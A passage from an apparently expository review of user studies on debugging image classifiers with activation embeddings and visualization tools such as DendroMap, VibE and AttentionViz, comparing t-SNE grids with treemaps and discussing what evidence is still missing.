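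The students also often disagreed. All three gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the 40 groups from PlaneSpot and Domino, including a PlaneSpot group they described as broccoli on pizza. For 30 per cent of the groups, all three descriptions differed. Several students wanted to see more images to test their ideas. Johnson and colleagues propose tools that search for counterexamples, because existing tools mostly retrieve images that resemble those behind the user's first guess.

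### Debugging with and without an embedding

No one appears to have published an experiment in which people debugged the same model with and without an embedding of its activations, though two studies come close.

*DendroMap* (2022) compared two ways of displaying images by a classifier's hidden activations. One was a t-SNE plot whose points had been moved onto a grid and replaced by the images. The other was a treemap, made of nested rectangles that each hold a cluster of similar images. The treemap's clusters came from the full activation vectors, so the study also tested whether people need a two-dimensional embedding. Each of the 20 participants used both displays, with different images in each.

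| Measure | t-SNE grid | Treemap |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy of the classifier on groups that participants chose as accurate | 92.2% | 93.2% |
| Participants who found a plausible labelling error | 12 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Rating for detailed analysis, out of 7 | 5.15 | 6.05 |

Participants took about the same time with both displays. The difference in accuracy was not significant, and three more people finding a labelling error is weak evidence of an advantage. Participants rated the treemap significantly higher for detailed analysis. The grid may have put t-SNE at a disadvantage, because moving the points separated some neighbours that the ordinary t-SNE plot had kept together. Every participant had a display based on activations, so the study cannot show whether activations help people debug a model.

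In *Evaluating how interactive visualizations can assist in finding samples*, Song, Ramos and Bodik (2023) compared people with and without plots, but the plots did not use activations. Twenty employees of a technology company looked for mistakes by models that detect construction workers in video and classify their apparent size. Ten could only search for images with queries. The other ten could also use a timeline of the models' predictions and a scatterplot whose axes were the scores of two models, which made disagreements between the models easy to spot. The group with the plots found more errors and more kinds of errors.

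Repeating this experiment with an embedding in place of the score plot would provide the missing evidence. Participants would also need to explain what causes the errors, and researchers would need to test those explanations on new images, as Johnson and colleagues did. Counting only the errors that participants find would miss the harm done by convincing but false explanations.

Practitioners' opinions give some idea of what an embedding tool should show. *VibE* (2025) describes a tool for finding groups of images on which a vision model does badly. Four of the experts consulted had previously worked only with accuracy figures for such groups, and two others had used simple charts. Everyone in the case study compared images the model handled well with ones it handled badly, and the paper reports that seeing the images helped people interpret an embedding. Experts who tried *AttentionViz*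 (2023), which embeds vectors from the attention layers of transformers, liked being able to see the whole model at once, though one raised the difficulties of using such projections. These comments don't show whether either tool made diagnoses more accurate.
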